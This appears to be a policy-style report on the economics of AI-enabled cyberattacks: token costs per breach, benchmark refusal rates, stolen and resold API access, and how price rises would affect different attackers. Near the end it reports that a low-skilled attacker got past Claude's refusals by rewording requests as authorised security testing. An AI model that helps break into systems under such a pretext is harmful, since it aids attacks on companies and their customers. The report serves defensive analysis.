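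*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) examines how models' results change with the budget. It uses Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-competition challenges in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text. Each model tried every challenge three times in a sealed environment, with a spending limit it did not know about. A refusal counted as a failure.

| Model | Limit per attempt | Challenges solved | Attempts refused | Cost per challenge solved |
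| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | none solved |

The costs in the last column are probably about three times too high. Claude Opus 4.8's total bill was $94.58, but the limit capped one round of 39 challenges at $81.90. So the bill seems to cover all three rounds, while the number of challenges solved is the average for one round. If so, GPT-5.5 solved challenges for about 39 cents each.

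GPT-5.6 Sol solved less than a tenth of the challenges. It looks like the best value in the table, at 42 cents per challenge, because a refusal uses hardly any tokens. An attacker who wanted to solve the rest would have to get around its safeguards, and the token bill for a solved challenge doesn't include the time and failed attempts this takes.

The two DeepSeek rows show how quickly the returns on extra spending diminish. When the limit rose from $0.80 to $2.10, the model solved four more challenges and the total bill rose by $18.45, so each additional solution cost $4.61, about four and a half times the average at the lower limit. The easy challenges are cheap to solve, and the extra money goes to hard ones, many of which the model still fails.

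Competition challenges are small puzzles, and attacking a company network is a much longer job. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a new range called Zero Energy. The designers of earlier ranges, including the one Mythos Preview took over in the spring, had planted flaws in them. Zero Energy's designers planned it against likely attacks and reviewed its security, as a careful company would, so the model had to find a way in that nobody had planted.

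In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The test was easier than a real attack by an ordinary customer because AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A head start can save a lot of tokens. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier on the same system. Real attackers sometimes get the same benefit when a network's owner has only partly cleaned up after a previous intrusion.

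Even with those reservations, the cost has fallen sharply since the spring. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt on the earlier range. If it used them all, and nearly all were tokens it read, an attempt would have cost $2,500 at list price, or about $475 with 90% of the text cached. It succeeded three times in ten, so each takeover would have cost between about $1,600 and $8,300, compared with $168 for a harder job done by a newer model eight months later.

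### When the bill is large

The most expensive case with a published cost is an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for a US standard. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

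Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack had no victims, but it gives an idea of what it costs to have a model produce original research. The spending came to about $1,700 an hour. The total would have paid for the operator of the shop campaign to break into 2,000 websites at $50 each.

A criminal who wants money would usually choose the websites. An intelligence service might prefer the research, since a weakness in a widely used signature scheme could let it forge software updates or identities for years. Doubling token prices would add $100,000 to the cost of the HAWK attack, which might deter a small research group, but only $50 to the cost of breaking into a shop.

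Models still cannot hack some targets at the budgets that testers use. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none. The average cost of a solved challenge leaves out categories in which a model solved nothing, so it makes hacking look cheaper than it is.

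### How success grows with spending

AISI ran AI models on its cyber ranges with different token budgets and counted the attack steps they completed. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports the results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. One range was a company network that requires 32 steps to take over.

Progress rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

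steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *b* is the number of extra steps gained from a tenfold increase in tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get these gains, only a larger token budget.

The number of steps a model completes grows with the logarithm of the tokens it uses, so each further step costs more than the last. If *b* is 6, a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens completes 16 with 100 million and 22 with a billion. At $1 per million tokens, those amounts cost $10, $100 and $1,000.

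The same relationship limits what a price rise can do. If the price doubles, an attacker with $100 gets 50 million tokens instead of 100 million, and the model completes about 14 steps instead of 16 (6 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 1.8 fewer). A tenfold price rise would mean six fewer steps. If the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found on other tasks, the same $100 buys four to six more steps each year.

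Losing two steps can still matter, because an attacker who gets through 30 of 32 steps may have nothing to sell. A small drop in the average number of steps completed could therefore turn some successful attacks into failures. The effect would be largest for attackers whose budgets are only just big enough. Attackers whose agents finish with tokens to spare would pay more but still succeed.

Better models have made more difference than bigger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If each tenfold increase in tokens adds six steps (a *b* of 6), gaining those eight steps from extra tokens alone would take about 22 times as many tokens. A weak model probably gains fewer than six steps from each tenfold increase.

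### Whether money now limits attackers more than skill

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, argues more broadly from results like these that lack of funding increasingly limits attackers more than lack of expertise does. If that is right, it supports the argument from cheap access, because higher prices reduce what attackers can buy with the same funding.

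There is good evidence that expertise matters less than it did. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that researchers at OALABS recovered from a server. The attacker often typed only vague requests, and Claude researched the exposed systems, identified possible flaws, wrote the exploit code and collected passwords. The operator of the shop campaign also gave very short instructions, although whoever built the automated supply of targets knew something about software.

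The results from AISI's ranges are weaker evidence because nobody was defending them. An agent could fail repeatedly and lose only tokens, but in a company with a security team, each failed login or strange command is a chance for someone to notice. If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting an intruder in any given hour, an agent that needs 5.3 hours, like the quickest run on Zero Energy, escapes detection 76% of the time, while one that needs 23 hours escapes only 31% of the time. Past some point, a larger token budget may increase the risk of detection more than it helps the attack, unless the agent can also avoid being noticed. RAND recommends that future tests include active defenders, partly because models are close to mastering the passive targets.

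The shop campaign partly fills the gap, since its targets were real companies with whatever defences they had. Only 8% of its attempts succeeded, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time on Zero Energy. The two are hard to compare, because the campaign probably used cheaper models and spent far less on each target. Still, that success rate was enough to get into 100 companies. Being detected at most targets is a much smaller problem for an attacker who does not care which shop is breached than for a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

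Most of those attackers also seem to exploit ordinary mistakes. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. But the agency added that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no capability they could not already get, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks had changed. In this kind of attack, tokens mainly replace hours of routine labour, whereas in cases like HAWK they replace rare expertise and the bill is much larger.

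Real operations also still involve human skill. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who controlled a DeepSeek agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent found targets, looked up their weaknesses, fetched exploit tools and launched attacks without further instructions. But the attacks with confirmed impact were the ones the attacker carried out manually.

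Almost anyone who can run Cairn can afford $50, or even $180, for a breach. Cost still limits how many targets an attacker can try at once, and it makes projects like the HAWK attack too expensive for most criminals. So the NCSC's reading fits large campaigns and original research better than it fits a single break-in.

Access to the right model can limit an attacker more than money or skill. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy even with its safeguards off, while GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded for the price of a hotel room. With its safeguards on, Claude Fable 5 refused every Cybench challenge that GPT-5.5 solved for about a dollar or less. An attacker who wants the strongest model therefore has to find a way to use it that the provider will not refuse or cut off, and the list price is only part of the cost of doing so.

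## Stolen and resold access: what attackers actually pay

Some attackers pay much less than the provider's price for access to AI models. Resellers advertise access at roughly 2 to 60% of that price, and attackers who use credentials they stole themselves pay nothing. Nobody has published what share of attackers get access in these ways. Higher provider prices could lead to more theft or less, and the evidence does not show which.

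### The effective price

The effective price of access is everything an attacker gives up to get a certain amount of useful work from a model. It includes the fee, if there is one, the time spent finding a supplier, and any credit lost when the supplier disappears. Refusals and bans add to it, because the attacker pays for requests that produce nothing and has to replace accounts that the provider closes. As a formula:

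effective price = (money paid + value of time spent) ÷ useful tokens received

Buyers of resold access can get far fewer useful tokens than they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to pass customers' requests on to official models. It tested eight models at each of three popular services, and in 11 of the 24 tests the answers did not fit the pattern that distinguishes the advertised model from others. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

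Suppose an attacker pays $60 for tokens with a list price of $600. If 11 in every 24 tokens come from a useless substitute, only $325 worth are usable. If the reseller then shuts down with a quarter of the credit unspent, the usable amount falls to about $244. The attacker has paid about 25% of the list price per useful token, instead of the advertised 10%. Adding $25 for an hour spent finding the reseller would raise that share to 35%.

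The buyer in this example gets a large discount even under these pessimistic assumptions. A failed fingerprint test does not prove that the reseller swapped the model, and a weaker model may still do part of the job. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time of writing, but their customers lost only their remaining credit.

A reseller can also read everything its customers send. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* points out that resellers have a financial reason to keep those prompts and sell them. An attacker's prompts are a record of a crime, so this may matter more to an attacker than to someone building a website. In return, the attacker gets some anonymity, since many of these services accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal information.

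### Where resellers get their tokens

In August 2026, Unit 42 reported on "transfer stations", services that sell access to frontier models at a fraction of the retail price through accounts their customers do not own. Many advertise in Chinese on ordinary shopping sites such as Taobao. Unit 42 attributes the demand to high token prices and regional restrictions. American providers do not sell their best models in China.

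The trade is well organised. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, describes merchants who sell accounts and payment cards, operators who combine dozens or hundreds of accounts into a pool, and relays that compete on price to sell access to the pool. Many operators run both a pool and a relay. The market also has price-comparison sites and affiliate programmes.

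A reseller who bought tokens at full price and sold them at a discount would lose money, so resellers need a cheaper source. Unit 42 says many turn to stolen credentials. The security company Sysdig named this kind of theft LLMjacking, after "large language model". Stolen credentials seem plentiful. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined one batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers and given away by criminals as a free sample. The batch contained 24 working API keys for AI services and 164 unexpired login sessions for Anthropic accounts.

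Free credit is another source of resold access. One seller that Okta studied advertised that it pooled accounts holding the $100 bonus that Amazon's cloud service gives new customers. It charged 5 to 15% of the official token price and had 881 users. At those prices, a $100 bonus brings in $5 to $15, so the seller profits only if each new account costs less than that. Stricter identity checks could raise that cost enough to make the business unprofitable, even if token prices stayed the same. Anthropic began to require identity documents for some new accounts in April 2026.

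### Advertised discounts

Advertised prices vary widely. The table combines figures from Okta and Lenhard with those from three other sources. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* covers a marketplace for stolen access from January 2026. Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) summarises Google's findings on a reseller that offered an unlimited plan. Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) gives a reseller's price for GLM, a Chinese open-weight model.

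| Offer | Advertised price | Share of official price | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketplace for stolen access | 40–60% off | 40–60% | Techzine |
| Unlimited monthly plan | about $60, against $100–250 | 24–60% | Duggan |
| Claude tokens from free cloud credit | 5–15% of official price | 5–15% | Okta |
| GLM, per million tokens read | $0.053, against $1.12 | about 5% | Pogorelec |
| $3,333 of credit for Anthropic models | 425 yuan (about $60) | about 2% | Lenhard |

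Lenhard tracks 49 relays, but the median discounts of 94 to 98% that the article highlights are for the ten cheapest, so those prices are not typical.

A relay could also, in principle, charge 2% of the API list price without stealing access, by dividing subscriptions among its customers in breach of the provider's terms. The $200 subscription that can yield $14,000 of use at list price costs 1.4 cents per dollar of that use. Some of the cheapest resold access may therefore depend on the subscription discounts that providers have started to reduce.

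Discounts like these would make an already cheap attack even cheaper. The campaign against online shops used about $50 worth of tokens per breach. At 5 to 15% of the official price, the same tokens would have cost $2.50 to $7.50.

### Who pays the bill

The owner of a stolen credential usually gets the bill. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a small Mexican company that normally spent $180 a month on Google's AI models. In February 2026 someone used the company's key to run up about $82,000 in roughly two days. The company asked Google for relief and had received none when the story appeared in March. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse and that such a bill could bankrupt a small business.

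Larger organisations have lost more. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November, draws on the work of Mandiant, the Google subsidiary that companies hire after a break-in. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the Google report as finding more than $100,000 of fraudulent charges in a single day in some incidents, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the reseller with the $60 unlimited plan passed almost $1 million in costs to one company. The reseller would have needed to sell about 16,000 monthly plans to collect that much.

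These figures show how bad a case can get, but not how common theft is. Duggan notes that Google gives no number of incidents or victims and no total loss, only large cases it chose to present. Companies are also more likely to call investigators after a big loss than a small one. Unit 42 and Okta also each mention a victim billed nearly $1 million, and some of these reports may describe the same case. All three companies sell security products or services, so they benefit when customers worry about theft.

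The bill is also much larger than the provider's computing cost, which would be about $150,000 for a $1 million bill at Anthropic's estimated margin of 85%. Unless it was short of capacity, the provider could waive the whole bill and lose only that much. If the victim pays, the provider profits from the stolen tokens, which weakens its financial incentive to catch the theft early. Okta reports that some providers still detect the abuse, log the affected customers out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

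When the tokens come from free credit, the company that gave the credit away bears the cost. It may not notice for a while, since no customer gets an unexpected bill.

### Who buys it

Much of the demand comes from people doing ordinary work. Unit 42 says transfer stations' customers are "in many cases" developers looking for inexpensive access. Zhang and colleagues found the 17 services they studied in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where some closed models are unavailable. For these buyers, a reseller may be the only way to use a particular model at any price.

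Other customers buy in bulk for distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers. Lenhard lists it as one of the three main uses of relays, along with buying cheap tokens and getting around regional blocks. A few such buyers could account for a large share of the tokens.

Attackers also use this supply. The security company Bitsight, whose research Pogorelec describes, followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller marketing an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, so the key's owner pays for attacks on other people's systems. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines. Some thieves run their own agents on the access they steal instead of reselling it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. John Hultquist, chief analyst at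 Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that better protection of credentials would help prevent "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

No published figures separate attackers from the other buyers. The closest comparison is Okta's impression that the Chinese-language market is much larger than the English-language criminal one. But language doesn't reliably indicate purpose, since the operator of the shop campaign also worked in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues searched for the services in research code and Bitsight read criminal forums, so the first were bound to find researchers and the second criminals.

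For the argument about prices, the share of attackers who use resold or stolen access matters more than the share of resellers' customers who are attackers. The two can be very different. Suppose resellers have 200,000 customers, 1,000 of whom are attackers, and 2,000 attackers use AI in total. Attackers are then only 0.5% of resellers' customers, but half of all attackers who use AI buy from resellers.

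### How a higher list price would affect theft

Okta argues that as frontier models become more expensive, the incentive to steal access grows. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the stolen account has a spending cap. A stolen key stops working when someone notices the theft or when the account reaches its cap, whichever comes first:

tokens obtained = the smaller of (tokens per day × days until someone notices) and (spending cap ÷ list price)

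Suppose a thief steals an API key with no spending cap and resells 100 million tokens a day for ten days at 10% of the list price of $4 per million. The victim's bill is $4,000 and the thief earns $400. If the list price doubles and nothing else changes, the bill rises to $8,000 and the thief's income to $800. The thief then has more reason to steal keys, and attackers who buy from the thief get as many tokens as before.

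If the same account has a cap of $2,000, the thief gets 500 million tokens at $4 per million or 250 million at $8, and earns $200 either way. Doubling the price halves the number of tokens without making the key more valuable. The same happens if a customer has no cap but cancels the key once the bill reaches a certain size. A $100 free credit bonus also buys half as many tokens when the price doubles.

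A higher price therefore encourages the theft of accounts without spending limits and reduces what thieves can get from accounts with them. It might also lead more customers to set limits. The best evidence for this comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, which METR says meant there was "no natural token spend ceiling". METR later added spending alerts where it could.

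METR is only one organisation, and it gives other reasons for missing the theft: its own tests use huge numbers of tokens, its staff were used to strange error messages, and it could not then set a spending limit on that kind of key. Victims who did pay for their tokens missed large thefts too. The Mexican company's $82,000 bill built up in just two days. Unit 42 explains that many providers do not limit usage by default and bill only at the end of a billing period. Even a customer who is careful about costs may therefore learn of a theft too late.

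The evidence that rising costs drive theft is no stronger. Okta and Unit 42 both link the growth of theft to rising token costs, but neither measured the connection. The price of a given level of ability has fallen while theft has spread, and the newest models are more useful to thieves.

How much a victim loses depends on which model the thief uses. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* reports that by 2024 Sysdig had found that theft could cost a victim over $100,000 a day when thieves used leading models such as Claude 3 Opus. TechRadar describes a more recent thief who deliberately chose premium models. But the most expensive models are usually also the most capable, so a preference for them is weak evidence about the effect of price alone.

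It is therefore unclear whether a general price rise would increase or reduce the supply of stolen tokens. Providers could investigate this because they can see which models the thieves use. For example, OpenAI could have compared the theft of GPT-5.6 Luna tokens before and after it cut the model's price by 80% in July 2026, allowing for the increase in ordinary use.

Spending caps are a more reliable remedy than higher prices. OpenAI and Anthropic already let customers set them, and Google, Unit 42 and Okta recommend them. If providers turned on a modest cap by default, a customer who usually spends $180 a month might lose a few hundred dollars to a thief instead of $82,000. Customers would pay the same price per token, although some would have to ask for a higher limit as their usage grew.

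A price rise could also push more ordinary users towards resellers. Zhang and colleagues list high prices, payment barriers and regional blocks as reasons people use these services. More customers would make theft and fake accounts more profitable. In the short run, those customers would also compete with attackers for the same cheap tokens, which could raise resale prices until supply grew.

Attackers who already buy from resellers would pay only part of any increase in the list price. The cost of stealing a key does not depend on the list price, so competition between resellers might hold their prices down. If the list price doubled and a reseller passed on the whole increase, an attacker who now pays 10% of the list price for Claude Opus 5.5 would pay 80 cents per million input tokens instead of 40, which is still a fifth of what legitimate customers pay today.

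## How attackers would respond to higher prices

Doubling the price of tokens would probably stop few attacks that are already very profitable. It would matter most for attacks that earn little more than their tokens cost, and for novices with little to spend. States and ransomware groups could pay many times today's prices. Other attackers could use fewer tokens or cheaper models. If token use per attack keeps falling as it did in 2025, the savings would offset a doubling in roughly three to six months.

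### What makes an attack worthwhile

An attacker who is after money compares the cost of an attack with what it is likely to bring in. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put this comparison into a simple equation:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit

They consider a capable criminal group that is short of both money and working time, and for simplicity they assume it can trade one for the other.

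The equation explains why criminals have mostly attacked popular software. Understanding a program well enough to find a flaw in it takes about as much work whether the program has a thousand users or a million. If that work costs $1,000 and the average user brings in 20 cents, the attacker needs more than 5,000 users to make a profit.

AI makes programs with few users worth attacking because it lowers the cost of attacking them. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as possibly vulnerable, and 19 of those were. Higher token prices would make this kind of search more expensive again, so they would protect obscure software first.

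The same paper shows how the token price determines what stolen data must be worth to justify using a model. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 for $1.50. A language model found over 600, but cost $60 to $100. They calculated that the model was the better choice if a password was worth more than 40 cents. Doubling the token price would raise that threshold to about 80 cents. A thief who could sell passwords for $5 each would still use the model, while one who got 50 cents would return to the scanning tool and still find about 300 passwords to sell.

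### The break-even price

The equation covers a whole campaign, but an agent usually works on one target at a time. For a single attempt, it becomes:

expected profit = s × V − n × p − c

Here *s* is the chance of success, *V* is what a successful breach is worth, *n* is the number of tokens in millions, *p* is the price per million, and *c* is every other cost. The break-even price is the one at which expected profit is zero:

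break-even price = (s × V − c) ÷ n

Suppose a breach is worth $1,000 to an attacker, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and costs other than tokens are $10 per attempt. An attempt is then worth $40 on average before token costs. If it takes 20 million tokens, the attacker breaks even at $2 per million. The attacker would expect to make $20 per attempt at $1 per million and lose $20 at $3. A better model that needed only 10 million tokens would raise the break-even price to $4.

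The other costs include the attacker's time. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) defines a "shadow price" of tokens, which is the price the user pays plus the value of the human time each token takes up. Suppose someone whose time is worth $25 an hour spends an hour watching an agent use 10 million tokens. Their time adds $2.50 per million tokens, so if the list price is $4 per million, the full price is $6.50. Doubling the list price to $8 raises the full price to $10.50, an increase of only 62%.

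Some attackers run out of money long before they run out of profitable attempts. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, argues that the important question is now how many attempts an attacker can afford. If each attempt has the same small chance of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − s)^N

where *N* is the number of attempts. Take a budget of $20,000 and a 0.1% chance per attempt. At $20 per attempt, the attacker can afford 1,000 attempts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. At twice the price, the chance is 39%, and at ten times the price it is under 10%. A price rise therefore affects an attacker with a fixed budget even when every attempt is still worth making.

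In practice, attempts are rarely independent. lucavauda points out that agents can pass on what they learn, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. If an attack includes a step the model cannot do, no number of attempts will help.

### A thin margin in smart contracts

Attacks on smart contracts come closest to the kind that a small price rise would stop. In a 2025 study for Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much AI agents could steal from these programs in a simulator. They could put a dollar value on each flaw because an attacker who exploits one takes cryptocurrency directly, without having to sell stolen data or negotiate a ransom.

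They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The bill was $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The agent found two flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694, a profit of $218. A price rise of about 6% would have wiped that out:

$3,694 ÷ $3,476 ≈ 1.06

A real attacker might have made no profit even at the original price, because the $218 leaves out the operator's time and the cost of laundering the money.

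But the result depends heavily on luck and timing. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 when the researchers tested it in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June. At the June value, the two exploits together would have brought in about $20,200, and the price of model tokens could have risen almost sixfold before the attack lost money. If the agent had missed that flaw, the attack would have lost about $2,300 at the price the researchers paid.

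Most of the income from this kind of theft comes from a few large finds. Xiao and colleagues also tested agents on contracts that real attackers had robbed in 2025. The agents exploited 19 of them, and the two most valuable accounted for 92% of the money. An attacker who keeps scanning may lose money for weeks and then recover it all from one contract. The average profit in a small sample is therefore a poor guide to the price at which such an attacker would give up.

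The most expensive model can also be the best value. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked other pools of money with the same weakness. An attacker would have paid thousands of dollars more in tokens to get the extra $2.4 million.

### The online shops at 2, 10 and 70 times the price

The campaign against online shops, which spent roughly $50 on tokens per breach, could have absorbed a much larger price rise. The table shows how that cost would change if prices rose and the operator changed nothing. The last two columns add $10 per breach for the operator's time and show how much each saleable breach would have to earn to cover the costs.

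| Price | Tokens for the campaign | Tokens per breach | Needed if every breach sells | Needed if one in four sells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | $5,000 | $50 | $60 | $240 |
| 2 times | $10,000 | $100 | $110 | $440 |
| 10 times | $50,000 | $500 | $510 | $2,040 |
| 70 times | $350,000 | $3,500 | $3,510 | $14,040 |

Nobody has published what the breaches earned. If one in four gave the operator 300 card numbers that sold for $10 each, each of those breaches would be worth $3,000, and the campaign would break even at almost 15 times the price. It would therefore still make money at ten times the price, but not at 70 times.

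The 70-fold increase is an extreme case. It applies to an attacker who uses a $200 subscription to its limit and then has to pay API prices for the same use. An attacker who already paid API prices would not face this increase.

The campaign seems to have used DeepSeek's models as well as Claude. If half of the $5,000 went on Claude and only Claude's price rose tenfold, the bill would be $27,500, or $275 per breach, even if the operator didn't move any work to DeepSeek.

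A big enough price increase could still have stopped the campaign from starting. An operator can risk $5,000 without knowing whether the breaches will sell, but fewer people could risk $50,000, even on a campaign with a good expected profit.

### Which attackers are most sensitive to price

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale of attackers from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions). Attackers near the top usually have more money, so they should care less about token prices. But how attackers respond also depends on what they want and how they make money.

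States are the least sensitive to price. A spy agency wants information, and its budget doesn't depend on selling it. The state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 targeted about 30 organisations. If each had cost $10,000 in tokens, the total would have been $300,000. A national intelligence service could easily pay double that. North Korea's hackers steal for profit but are hardly more sensitive. lucavauda cites estimates that they took $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. A token bill of $1 million would be 0.05% of that, and at 70 times the price it would be 3.5%.

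Prices for rare exploits are another indication of what well-funded attackers will pay. The broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone, up to $5 million for the Android equivalent and up to $3 million for a Chrome exploit, according to lucavauda. Vlcek reports in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the highest price on the market rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now between $7 million and $9 million. If a search that costs $100,000 in tokens has a 10% chance of finding a $7 million exploit, its expected return is $700,000, so the token price could rise sevenfold before the search stopped being profitable.

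Vlcek argues that these prices have held up because an exploit is valuable only while few people know about it. One known to a single buyer can be worth millions, but it soon loses its value if any public model can find the flaw. Vlcek's company sells a tool for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers think public models are not enough. The prices are also offers and maximums, and they may have risen partly because phones have become harder to hack. Even so, if anyone could find an iPhone exploit by buying enough tokens, competition between sellers should have pushed the price down. For exploits like these, attackers are probably limited much more by ability than by the cost of tokens.

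Ransomware groups are also fairly insensitive to token prices, because one ransom can cover the cost of many breaches where the victim doesn't pay. Suppose a group spends $500 on tokens for each breach, ten times as much as the shop campaign, and one victim in 20 pays $100,000. The average breach then brings in $5,000. If other costs are $2,000 per breach, the token price could rise sixfold before the group lost money.

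Mass low-value fraud has much thinner margins. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied underground forums using an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and found that AI had been most useful in get-rich-quick schemes, such as mass-produced blogs, e-books and romance scams. Many of these schemes earn very little per item, so their operators need to produce a lot, and some make only a few hundred dollars a week.

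Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 messages of 300 tokens each. At $10 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Sonnet 5.5, generating the messages costs $300. If they bring in $500, doubling the price turns a $200 profit into a $100 loss. But the fraudster could easily switch to a much cheaper model that can also write a convincing message. At a tenth of the original price, the messages would cost $30. Fraud of this kind is therefore much more sensitive to the price of generated text in general than to the price of frontier models.

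Hobbyists and activists do not need an attack to earn back what it costs. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the hackers who defaced the US Justice Department's website in 1996. Such attackers are limited by what they are willing to spend. Someone with $50 a month gets half as many tokens when the price doubles, and may give up if the agent keeps stopping halfway. Some use stolen API keys and avoid the bill entirely. Anthropic (2026) describes an activist who ran a campaign against several victims this way.

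### Two pictures of the novice

Novices usually have little money, so a price rise should deter more of them than of any other group. How much harm that would prevent depends on what they can do with AI, and the evidence on this conflicts.

Hughes and colleagues found that novices on the forums they studied got little use out of AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate there. People who could already program got more, mainly because the tools saved them time on ordinary software work. The researchers took 97,895 forum threads about AI from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by computer and read about 3,200 closely. When they later added threads up to July 10, 2026, they found that many more forum users had taken up Claude for coding since January, but beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it.

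Many users on the forums quickly reached their usage limits and looked for cheap premium accounts. One said that letting an AI tool work through a whole project would leave them "out of API credits by the end of the day". This is some evidence that novices are sensitive to price. It also suggests that if prices rose, many would look for a cheaper supplier before giving up.

A case from June 2026 suggests the opposite. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the low-skilled attacker who broke into at least 14 companies. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was inexperienced enough to ask Claude mid-campaign for help with a résumé that included the attacker's full name. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both at least a generation old at the time. The models refused ten times in more than 1,000 sessions, and the attacker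 usually got past a refusal by rewording the request as authorised security testing.

We can't tell from one attacker what novices usually do, and a study of forums can miss the few who do serious damage. Hughes and colleagues studied only open forums, and they acknowledge that people who meet in private may behave differently. They argue that if AI had given novices powerful new abilities, someone would have started selling tools or guides on the forums. That is reasonable for the period they studied, but their data end before the wave of attacks with free agent tools in autumn 2026.

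Other recovered logs suggest that the OALABS attacker was not a rare exception. Cisco's Talos security group studied AI sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using AI, mostly closed models, to develop attacks and find exploitable flaws. This sample has the opposite bias to the forum study, since it includes only people who used AI and accidentally exposed their logs.

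A price rise would have done nothing directly to stop the OALABS attacker, the novice who did the most damage in these sources, because the attacker was not paying for Claude. In February 2026 the attacker copied a software developer's entire Claude installation to another server and, judging by the logs, both the attacker and the developer then used it. The attacker also had other stolen copies of Claude.

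Novices who do pay for AI could use ready-made scripts instead, so they would stop using AI at a lower price than if they had no alternative. Suppose an AI agent brings in $100 per target on average and uses $20 worth of tokens, while a free script brings in $60. After token costs, the agent earns $20 more than the script. If the token price more than doubles, the script earns more, although the agent would still make a profit at almost five times the original price. The novice then switches to the script and continues to attack, so the average loss per target falls from $100 to $60 instead of to zero.

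### Extortionists with too many victims

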